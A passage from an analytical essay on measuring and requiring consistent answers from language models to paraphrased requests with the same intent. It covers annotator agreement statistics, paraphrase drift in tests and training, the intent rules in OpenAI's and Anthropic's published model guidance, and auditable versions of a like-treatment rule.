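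The five models were three versions of Meta's Llama 3 and two of Google's Gemma 3, all released by early 2025 and much weaker than current ones. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers from the two smaller Llama models and about 50% in those from the three larger models. But the model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored only slightly higher on the index than the one with 12 billion. Larger models also reacted more to wording, and the two smallest had the highest MVS. Kunievsky and Evans warn against reading those high scores as better comprehension, because a model whose answers barely respond to the prompt will barely respond to wording either. They suggest that the larger models' sensitivity to wording reflects overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in the training text.

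The size of that sensitivity is uncertain even without drift. The wording share averages about 16% across the models in one of the paper's robustness checks and 27% in another.

### What the human check found

Two annotators independently judged whether 200 paraphrases preserved the intent of the original. One said yes to 95% and the other to 91%. The paper's table gives the counts:

| | Annotator 2: same | Annotator 2: different | Total |
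|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: same | 175 | 15 | 190 |
| Annotator 1: different | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

The two raters agreed on 178 pairs, or 89%. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.869, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.869) / (1 − 0.869) = 0.16, as the paper reports. The paper doesn't report AC1, but we can calculate it from the counts. The overall share of "same" labels is 0.93, so chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, and AC1 is 0.87. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans, counts an AC1 of 0.80 or more as excellent.

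Kunievsky and Evans say that kappa is "mechanically low" because the annotators so rarely chose "different", and that it doesn't indicate substantive disagreement. Their own paper contains a good test of this. The same kind of check, again with two annotators and 200 items, asked whether a program had correctly extracted the number from a model's answer. The annotators rejected almost the same small share of items, but kappa was three times as high:

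| What the annotators judged | Share each rejected | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | If one objected, how often the other did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent preserved | 5% and 9% | 89% | 0.16 | 0.87 | 21% |
| Number extracted correctly | 6% and 9% | 93% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 53% |

So the rarity of objections alone doesn't explain the kappa of 0.16. With the same numbers of objections, kappa could have reached 0.69 if annotator 2 had objected to all ten pairs that annotator 1 objected to. The annotators seem to have had a much clearer idea of what a wrong number is than of what a changed intent is. AC1 is nearly the same for both judgments. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns against universal cut-offs such as "good" or "poor", which seems right for both coefficients.

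The low kappa doesn't show that the annotators were careless or that many paraphrases were bad. It is also very imprecise. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) recommends reporting a confidence interval with every coefficient. Here Cohen's approximate standard error is 0.17, so the plausible range runs from below zero to almost 0.5.

In the table, the drift rate depends heavily on whether one or both annotators must object. Both objected to 3 paraphrases (1.5%), and at least one objected to 25 (12.5%). The paper stresses the lenient count, noting that at least one annotator thought the intent had survived in 98.5% of cases. It doesn't say whether the 200 pairs came from the final ten wordings per question or from the larger pool, where drift is probably rarer.

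### Does drift affect every model alike?

Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that some drift remains. They argue that every model answered the same paraphrases, so drift may shift the absolute scores but is unlikely to explain the differences between models. However, models can react differently to the same drifted paraphrase, and the better ones should react more.

Take a simpler test that counts how often a model changes its answer after a rewrite. Let d be the share of rewrites that changed the request. Let v be how often the model changes its answer when the request is the same (unwarranted changes), and c how often it does so when the request has changed (warranted ones). The test treats every change as a fault, so

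measured inconsistency = (1 − d)v + dc

A better model can get a slightly worse score. Suppose model A makes unwarranted changes 5% of the time and warranted ones 60% of the time, while model B is better in both respects, at 2% and 90%. With d = 0.10, A scores 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 10.5%, and B scores 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 10.8%.

| Share of rewrites that drifted | Model A's measured inconsistency | Model B's measured inconsistency |
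|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.5% (both annotators objected) | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 7% (average of the two annotators) | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 12.5% (either annotator objected) | 11.9% | 13.0% |

The models' ranking reverses when d(0.90 − 0.60) exceeds (1 − d)(0.05 − 0.02), which means when d, the share of rewrites counted as drifted, is above 9.1%. Which model scores higher therefore depends on whether one annotator's objection is enough to count a rewrite as drifted.

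The formula has three unknowns and a test measures only their combination, so nobody can work out the quality of the rewrites from the models' answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tries to do this. It reports that models gave more distinct answers as it added paraphrases, and treats the orderly increase as confirmation that the paraphrases had kept enough of the meaning. But adding a wording can't reduce the number of distinct answers, and paraphrases that changed the meaning would increase it too.

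Scoring can also add false inconsistency. Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They report in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring methods that missed correct answers that were phrased unexpectedly. Such errors inflate v even when every rewrite is perfect.

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. Since neither term can be negative, v is at most the measured inconsistency divided by 1 − d. A model that scores 1% with 10% drift makes unwarranted changes at most 1.1% of the time. If it scored 10.5% with the same drift, v could be anywhere from 0.6% to 11.7%.

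Kunievsky and Evans measure variance instead of counting changed answers, but drift has a similar effect. Suppose that 7% of the paraphrases drifted, and that each of those moved a model's average answer about as far as switching to another intent at random. A model that ignored wording completely would then have a wording share of about 8% if its measured intent share was 50%, but only about 3% if its intent share was 20%. The same paraphrases would therefore inflate the wording share more for a model that responds more to intent.

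This could account for some of the larger models' sensitivity to wording, which the paper attributes to overfitting. It wouldn't explain their lower MVS, because this simple kind of drift would reduce that ratio to about 0.86 for both models. But if some of the drift is subtle and only the larger models detect it, their MVS would fall further. Drift could also explain why Gemma's estimates for event coordination varied, since a paraphrase that seemed to ask about one employee's hours instead of the whole department's should get a lower number. Across the models, answers to social planning questions depended more on wording than answers about health and nutrition, transport or personal finance, possibly because social planning questions are vaguer and their meaning is easier to change by accident.

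The reply is good enough to defend the main result, because a plausible amount of drift couldn't produce a gap between 20% and 50%. It is too weak to defend close comparisons between models, or the claim that larger models react more to mere wording.

### How high could a perfect judge score?

Disagreement also limits the scores in another kind of test, in which researchers grade a judge of intent against human labels. The agreement ceiling is the highest score that a perfect judge could expect against labels of a given reliability. Suppose two people label pairs "same" or "different", and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

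A = (1 − e)² + e²

For A = 0.84, the observed agreement between Microsoft's judges, this gives e² − e + 0.08 = 0, so e is about 0.088. (The other solution, 0.912, would mean the judges were nearly always wrong.) A perfect judge differs from a label only when the label is wrong, so it would match one person's labels about 91% of the time. A majority of three people is wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 2%, so a perfect judge would match majority labels about 98% of the time. If two people agreed on only 70% of pairs, the ceiling would be 82% against one person's labels and 91% against majority labels.

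The derivation assumes that every pair has one right label, that the judges are equally good, that they err as often on "same" pairs as on "different" ones, and that their errors are independent. The Microsoft corpus suggests these assumptions are too generous. A third judge settled disagreements there, so each label is in effect a majority vote of three, and under these assumptions 98% of the labels should be right. But on the pairs where Nangia and Bowman's five crowd workers all agreed, they contradicted the corpus label about a tenth of the time.

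Shared mistakes would explain this. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) allows for them by assuming only that annotators are at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right as they are overall. Under that assumption, the accuracy of two equally good annotators can't exceed the square root of their agreement, which is about 92% for an agreement of 0.84. So the 91% from the simple formula is close to the best case, and the real figure could be much lower. Taking a majority vote doesn't remove shared mistakes.

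The assumption about equal errors matters even more when most pairs are "same". The results of Kunievsky and Evans' check fit a drift rate of either 1% or 30%, depending on what one assumes about the annotators. Under the equal-error assumption, the formula converts their 89% agreement into an error rate of about 6% for each annotator. Only about 1% of the paraphrases would then have drifted, and most of the objections would be false alarms. If instead every objection was right and the annotators' only errors were missed changes, the estimate is much higher. Annotator 2 caught 3 of the 10 changes that annotator 1 found, or 30%. The 18 changes that annotator 2 found in all would then be 30% of the total, so 60 of the 200 paraphrases would have drifted. This second estimate is very rough, because it rests on three pairs and some objections were surely mistaken.

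### Why people's agreement doesn't limit models

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, though researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the upper limit. Microsoft's judges matched each other 84% of the time, but by the formula, a perfect judge would match either of them 91% of the time, because only one side of that comparison makes mistakes.

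Richie, Grover and Tsui show the same thing by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022). They simulated two annotators who followed the same rule but made many random errors, and trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's average kappa with them was 0.35. The annotators' random errors largely cancelled out in training, so the model learned which label was more likely and chose it every time. A model that lacked information the annotators used could still do worse than they did.

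In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model judge graded 168 images. Pairs of people had an average weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.53. The judge's kappa with their majority was 0.73, higher than for any pair of people. This comparison overstates the judge's advantage, because a majority is less erratic than one person. The judge's kappa with each person separately was between 0.53 and 0.58, so it agreed with people only slightly more than they agreed with each other on average.

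The 91% limit applies only to a judge who is right about the pairs. A model that has learned a dataset's labelling habits, as BERT did with Quora's, can score higher by repeating the labellers' mistakes. This also weakens a result from Xu and colleagues, who show that a model's agreement with majority labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy. Their proof assumes that where the labels are wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as the wrong one, which may not hold for a model trained on labels with the same mistakes.

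### Repairs

The most direct way to fix Kunievsky and Evans' test would be to have two people check every wording the models saw. The 1.8 million answers came from only 1,200 wordings, so at a minute each, the check would take each person 20 hours. It would replace an estimated drift rate with a label for each paraphrase. They should do it after the program has picked the most distant paraphrases, because that selection could raise the share whose intent has drifted.

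Larger collections need a model judge, and then a doubly labelled sample can help correct its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard correction for judges that mark answers right or wrong, and it works for drift too. It needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of drifted rewrites it flags) and specificity (the share of faithful ones it passes):

true drift rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

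*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected drift rate comes from solving an equation of the same form as the one for inconsistency, in which correct flags and false alarms add up to the total flagged. Suppose a judge flags 8% of rewrites, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected drift rate is 0.05 / 0.67, or 7.5%. If the specificity is really 93%, the corrected rate falls to 0.01 / 0.63, or 1.6%.

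*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor at telling the two labels apart. The correction also needs enough examples of the rare label. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three such examples, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. Kunievsky and Evans' sample also has just three paraphrases that both annotators called different. A team can collect more of these examples by having people label a larger share of the rewrites that the model judge flags as doubtful, then weighting the results to match the whole collection. *A Think Block* sampled its images evenly across the judge's scores and found that leaving out the weights seriously distorted the results.

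Another repair is to include requests that the team has changed on purpose. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes a dataset of political statements that has both paraphrases and edits that reverse the meaning, for instance by adding "not". A model that gives the same answer to all of them isn't robust, because it is ignoring the question. Changed controls also give an estimate of c for each model, and the inconsistency formula can then be solved for the quantity of interest:

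v = (measured inconsistency − dc) / (1 − d)

For Model A this gives (0.105 − 0.06) / 0.90 = 5%, and for Model B (0.108 − 0.09) / 0.90 = 2%, which restores the right order. Because d is a property of the rewrites, one estimate works for every model, but each model needs its own c. The controls should also resemble the drift that people find. A model will detect a change from walking to running far more often than one from "per household" to "per person", so using obvious changes to estimate c would make c too high and the estimate of v too low.

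Unchanged controls are useful too. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) argues that a 10% rate of changed answers means little until researchers know how often trivial edits have the same effect. Its trivial edits include changing "said" to "stated", "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "two" to "three". The last two may be harmless when a model only has to classify a report of an event, but they would change a request to book a table. Repeating exactly the same prompt avoids this problem. Kunievsky and Evans repeated each prompt 25 times.

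Finally, teams should report their results under both a strict and a lenient criterion. The strict set leaves out any rewrite that either judge rejected, and the lenient set leaves out only those that both rejected. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a strict filter, which dropped a rewrite if either of two model judges objected on any of four grounds. It kept 262 of 285 rewrites and found no reliable shift in the behaviour of the four models it tested. The researchers also inspected 50 of the rewrites and found no changes of meaning, though that sample is too small to rule out changes in about 6% of rewrites.

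A strict filter tends to leave closer paraphrases, so models may look more consistent partly because the test has become easier. That is a reason to publish the results from both the strict and lenient sets. If one model scores higher on the strict set and another scores higher on the lenient set, the test hasn't established which is more consistent.

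## Rules that require an AI system to treat requests with the same intent alike

If a rule for an AI system wrongly treats two requests as the same, people get the wrong help, whereas the same mistake in a test unfairly lowers a model's score. The simplest rule for treating requests alike is "if two requests have the same intent, respond in the same way". Developers can train models to follow it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published relevant guidance.

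### Training a model to answer alike

Consistency training is the most direct way to build the rule into a model. The developer records the model's reply to a request, rewords the request, and trains the model to give the same reply to the new version, so nobody has to write a correct answer. Researchers have used this to reduce flattery, for example by adding the user's opinion to a factual question and training the model to reply as it did without the opinion.

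If the model's first reply to the original question contains a mistake, the method trains it to repeat that mistake for every version of the question. The developer also has to check, as Kunievsky and Evans do, that the model still distinguishes between different requests, since a model that refused everything would be perfectly consistent.

Drift probably does more harm in training than in a test. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 reworded requests, and 7% of them have drifted (the average rejection rate in Kunievsky and Evans's check). Then 7,000 examples teach the model to ignore a difference that mattered. If most of the drift consists of added conditions, as in PersonaFactory, the model learns to overlook conditions. A consistency test with the same kind of drift would score this as an improvement.

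### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked its models to give the same facts in answer to an objective question however the user phrases it. This is a narrow form of the rule, because it lets the model change its tone and doesn't cover requests such as writing a speech. OpenAI also told the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

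That version is out of date. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and a larger rewrite followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the rewrite is organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) describes this value in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* as understanding what people actually want instead of following their instructions word for word.

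The new Spec also limits how far a model should go in inferring what people want. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that only follows instructions literally is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. In the Spec's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat the decision it predicts as one the user has already made.

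Under the Spec, the model should respond to the action a user wants. It may mention the user's further purpose but may not act on it uninvited. So if one person asks for help sending an angry email and another asks for help calming down first, the Spec does not authorize the model to treat the requests alike, even if both people want to stay on good terms with a colleague.

Under the new Spec, identical words should also get different replies in some cases. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other evidence to understand people's intentions.

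Anthropic relies more on general principles. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the best response overall. This addresses identical messages sent for different purposes, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

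For example, suppose 1,000 people ask how to open a front door without the key, and 990 are locked out while ten are burglars. If helping a locked-out person does one unit of good and helping a burglar does *h* units of harm, helping everyone is better than helping no one when 990 is more than 10*h*, which means *h* is below 99. If another 1,000 people ask how to open *someone else's* front door and 100 of them are burglars, helping is better only when *h* is below 9. If the harm is 50 units, the model should answer the first question but not the second.

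But some people who send the second message are helping a neighbour who is locked out and standing next to them. Like the people who are locked out themselves, they want to open a door with the owner's permission, but they get a different response because burglars are more likely to send the second message than the first. The approach therefore treats wording as evidence about who is asking, which the like-treatment rule seems to forbid. I think this is right when the possible harm is serious, but it means some honest people get a worse response because of how others use the same words.

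Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

### Why treat like requests alike?

Two landlords whose tenants have stopped paying rent ask a model for help. One asks, "How do I evict my tenant legally?" and the other asks, "How do I get my tenant out?" The first may simply have more education, better English or a friend who is a lawyer. If the model gives the first landlord a full explanation and the second a lecture about tenants' rights, it is choosing whom to help based on their vocabulary.

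A model could easily learn to respond to the kind of person who seems to be writing. Kunievsky and Evans point out that in the text models learn from, small differences in style often go together with the writer's personality or mood, even when writers want the same thing.

The case for the rule is clearest for factual questions. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tests whether models answer these questions differently when the description of the asker changes. It argues that the accurate answer to a simple factual question generally doesn't depend on who asks. A child and a professor may need different explanations of why the sky is blue, but the explanations shouldn't contradict each other.

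The rule also helps auditors find mistakes without knowing the right answer. If a model tells one landlord that the notice period is two weeks and another, with the same kind of lease in the same city, that it is two months, at least one answer is wrong.

A system can satisfy the rule by treating everyone equally badly, for example by giving two landlords the same wrong notice period. So the rule can only supplement other rules about accuracy and helpfulness.

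### When the same intent is not enough

Even if a model could identify intent perfectly, a rule that it must respond the same way to requests with the same intent would be wrong in some cases. OpenAI's December 2025 update to its Model Spec added principles for users aged 13 to 17, including that the model should refuse to take part in violent immersive role-play. The Spec can therefore require the model to treat an adult and a 15-year-old differently even when they want exactly the same scene.

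Who gives an instruction also matters. A user might ask an AI agent to forward a file to an accountant, or the agent might find the same instruction hidden in a web page. The agent should normally follow only the user's instruction, even though the requested action is the same. The 2025 Spec gave malicious instructions hidden in a website as an example of how a third party can mislead a model.

Newsroom America explains that developers direct their own applications within OpenAI's limits. A recipe app could therefore reasonably decline to answer either landlord, although a general chatbot should help both.

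A better rule would be "if two requests have the same intent and no other relevant difference, respond in the same way". This rule is more accurate but harder to enforce, because people can disagree about which differences are relevant as well as about intent.

### Who decides?

If the model decides whether two requests have the same intent, the rule hardly constrains it, because it can justify any difference in treatment by saying that the intents differed. Someone else has to judge whether the intents are the same, preferably before seeing the replies.

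The developer could publish examples of pairs of requests that count as having the same intent, but these are only useful if they cover cases that people find difficult. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. A list of same-intent pairs could easily have this fault, since the pairs everyone agrees on are the easiest to write. It would be more useful to collect pairs on which judges disagree and publish a ruling on each. Some people would still disagree with the rulings, especially on requests that might have a harmful purpose, but they would at least know what the rule required.

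Outside auditors could also judge whether two requests have the same intent. *SpecEval* (2025) audits models against their developers' own specifications. One model writes prompts to test each statement in a specification, the model under test responds, and the audit measures how well the responses follow the statement. An auditor can test many rules with one prompt at a time, but a rule requiring like treatment takes pairs of prompts, because a single reply doesn't show whether someone else would have received a different one. The auditor also needs a judgment, from a source other than the model under test, of whether the prompts in each pair have the same intent.

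There is little independent advice on how to write such rules. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) say the same about model specifications in general in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, which offers guidance and lists eight open problems.

### From eviction to harassment in five steps

Suppose a developer tries to sort requests into classes, with one kind of response for each class. This works only if sameness carries over. If request A has the same intent as B, and B has the same intent as C, then A must have the same intent as C. Mathematicians call this property transitivity. Exact sameness has it, but "close enough" doesn't, as these six requests show:

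1. How do I evict my tenant legally?
2. How do I get my tenant out legally?
3. How do I get my tenant out?
4. How do I make my tenant leave?
5. How do I make my tenant want to leave?
6. How do I make my tenant uncomfortable enough to leave?

Many judges would accept each request as a fair rewording of the one before it, but hardly anyone would say the same of the first and last, because the first asks about a legal procedure and the last asks how to harass someone. Yet if the rule requires the same response to both requests in each neighbouring pair, it also requires the same response to the first and last.

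The same thing happens by accident when a model rewrites its own rewrites. If each step preserves the request with probability 0.95, and the steps are independent, ten steps preserve it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. After 14 steps the probability is below a half. (This ignores the small chance that a later rewrite happens to undo an earlier change.)

The result depends on who judges the steps. At the lenient pass rate of 98.5% from Kunievsky and Evans's check, ten steps would preserve the intent of 86% of requests, but at the strict rate of 87.5%, they would preserve it for only 26%.

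A test can avoid this problem by comparing every rewrite with the original instead of the previous rewrite. A rule for real users has no original, since any of the six requests might arrive first. The developer could instead choose a few reference requests and compare each new message with those. If two messages each have an independent 0.95 probability of matching the same reference, the probability that both match it is about 0.90, however many other messages arrive. But a message like "How do I make my tenant leave?" can fall between two references, since it could reasonably go with the question about eviction or the one about harassment.

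### Four versions that someone could check

An auditor can't check "same intent" without a more definite test. Here are four candidates, applied to requests 1 and 3 above ("How do I evict my tenant legally?" and "How do I get my tenant out?"):

| What the rule says | Verdict on the two requests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat requests alike if they differ only in spelling, word order or language | The rule doesn't apply | Most rewordings get no protection |
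| Treat requests alike if they have the same acceptable answers | Probably alike, but judges could split | Each pair needs many judgments |
| Replies to same-intent requests may differ by a set amount | Depends on what the auditor measures | The rule permits some unequal treatment |
| Judges may answer "undecided", which leads to a clarifying question or a human | Undecided | Help is slower, and the system has an easy way out |

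A rule that covers only a closed list of differences, such as misspellings, is the easiest version to check. The misspelt request "how do i legaly evict my tennant" should get the same help as the correct spelling, and a program could confirm that little else has changed. But the rule doesn't cover request 3, which drops the word "legally" and replaces "evict", even though a landlord who doesn't know the word "evict" is the kind of person the rule should protect.

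Even the listed changes aren't always harmless. Two extra letters turn "legal" into "illegal", and a change of word order can reverse who does what to whom. Changing the language can also change the right answer, because a landlord who asks about eviction in French is more likely to be in France, where the law is different. A safer list would allow only corrections of obvious misspellings, reordering that keeps each word's role, and translations where the country is already clear.

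**The same acceptable answers.** This version asks judges to compare answers instead of guessing what someone had in mind. Some evidence suggests that people can do this fairly well. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) borrows rules from trivia contests, whose organisers have spent decades trying to make rulings consistent. Its seven rules accept well-known alternative names and extra detail that doesn't contradict the reference answer, but require exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation. For example, "Joseph Biden" counts as "Joe Biden", but "2021" is wrong when the reference answer is January 20, 2021.

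Crowd workers used these rules to judge whether models' answers were correct. On the 6,626 answers that two people judged, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75. That is higher than most of the agreement scores for paraphrases and rewrites described earlier, and it falls between Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions and his standard for good reliability. An alpha of 0.75 means that two judges disagreed on about 12.5% of the answers if half were correct, or about 8% if 80% were correct.

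But these were mostly short answers to factual questions, and comparing them still requires judging intent. Li and colleagues give the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower is. "Europe" is acceptable if that is the expected answer but wrong if the expected answer is "France", so a judge has to know how specific an answer the asker wanted. Experienced judges also change their minds. Judges on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* rejected "endoscope" when the expected answer was "laparoscope", then reversed their ruling.

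An explanation of the court procedure would be a good answer to both landlords' requests. "Offer the tenant money to leave by a fixed date" is a good answer to request 3, but a strict judge could say that it doesn't answer request 1, which asks about eviction. "Change the locks while they're out" would also get the tenant out, but it's illegal in many places. The system shouldn't suggest it to either landlord, so it doesn't distinguish the two requests. The verdict therefore depends on whether the offer of money counts as an acceptable answer to request 1.

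The more answers two judges check, the more likely they are also to disagree on at least one. If they have a 12.5% chance of disagreeing on each answer, independent of the others, they will agree on all ten answers in a set only 26% of the time. The auditor could require only most of the answers to suit both requests, but would then have to choose how many. Ten answers would also be a tiny sample of the acceptable responses to a request for a poem or a business plan.

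A rule can allow small differences between a model's replies to requests with the same intent. Under this rule, the auditor starts by comparing the replies. Suppose the model answers each landlord's request 100 times. It explains the court procedure in 98 replies to request 1 and 91 replies to request 3, and warns against changing the locks in 40 replies to request 1 and 75 replies to request 3. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the model passes on explaining the procedure, where the gap is 7 points, and fails on the warning, where the gap is 35.

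The failure may be unfair, because Request 3 leaves open whether the landlord is considering unlawful methods, and it makes sense to warn that landlord more often. The pass is also uncertain. With 100 replies to each request, the plausible range for the seven-point gap is about 1 to 13 points, so the true gap could be outside the tolerance. Even if the true gap is seven points, the rule allows seven more landlords in every hundred to miss out on the explanation because of their wording.

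Chains also cause a problem here. In Kunievsky and Evans's version with a tolerance, responses to requests with the same intent must be within a set distance of each other, and responses to requests with different intents must be further apart than that. Suppose three wordings lead the model to give the warning in 40%, 48% and 56% of its replies, and the tolerance is again ten points. The first two are 8 points apart, as are the last two, so under the rule all three must have the same intent. But the first and third are 16 points apart, which is too far for requests with the same intent, so the model fails however the three requests are sorted. An auditor can avoid the contradiction by using two thresholds, for example by counting gaps up to 10 points as alike, gaps over 20 as different, and anything between as undecided.

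An **"undecided" class** seems the most honest of the four when reasonable judges disagree, and it fits the current Spec well. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. For the landlords, one reply could explain the court procedure, mention that they could pay the tenant to leave, and warn against changing the locks. If that would be too long, the model could ask, "Do you want to go through the courts, or would you consider an agreement with your tenant?"

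Kunievsky and Evans's two annotators disagreed on 11% of paraphrases. At that rate, a service with a million messages a day would have 110,000 undecided cases. If people spent two minutes reviewing each one, they would need more than 3,600 hours a day. Human review is therefore realistic only for the few cases where a mistake would be serious, and the rest would need a clarifying question or a reply that covers several readings.

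A system could also avoid breaking the rule by calling every difficult pair undecided, so the developer should publish how often the system does this and set a limit. The developer should also check who gets the clarifying questions. If people who write in a second language get them twice as often as others, their wording still affects how quickly they get help.

These versions can be combined. A short closed list can strictly require the same treatment for changes that almost everyone agrees leave the intent the same. For all other changes, judges can compare acceptable answers, with the option of "undecided" when they disagree. The tolerance is better suited to auditing thousands of replies than to deciding how to answer one landlord.
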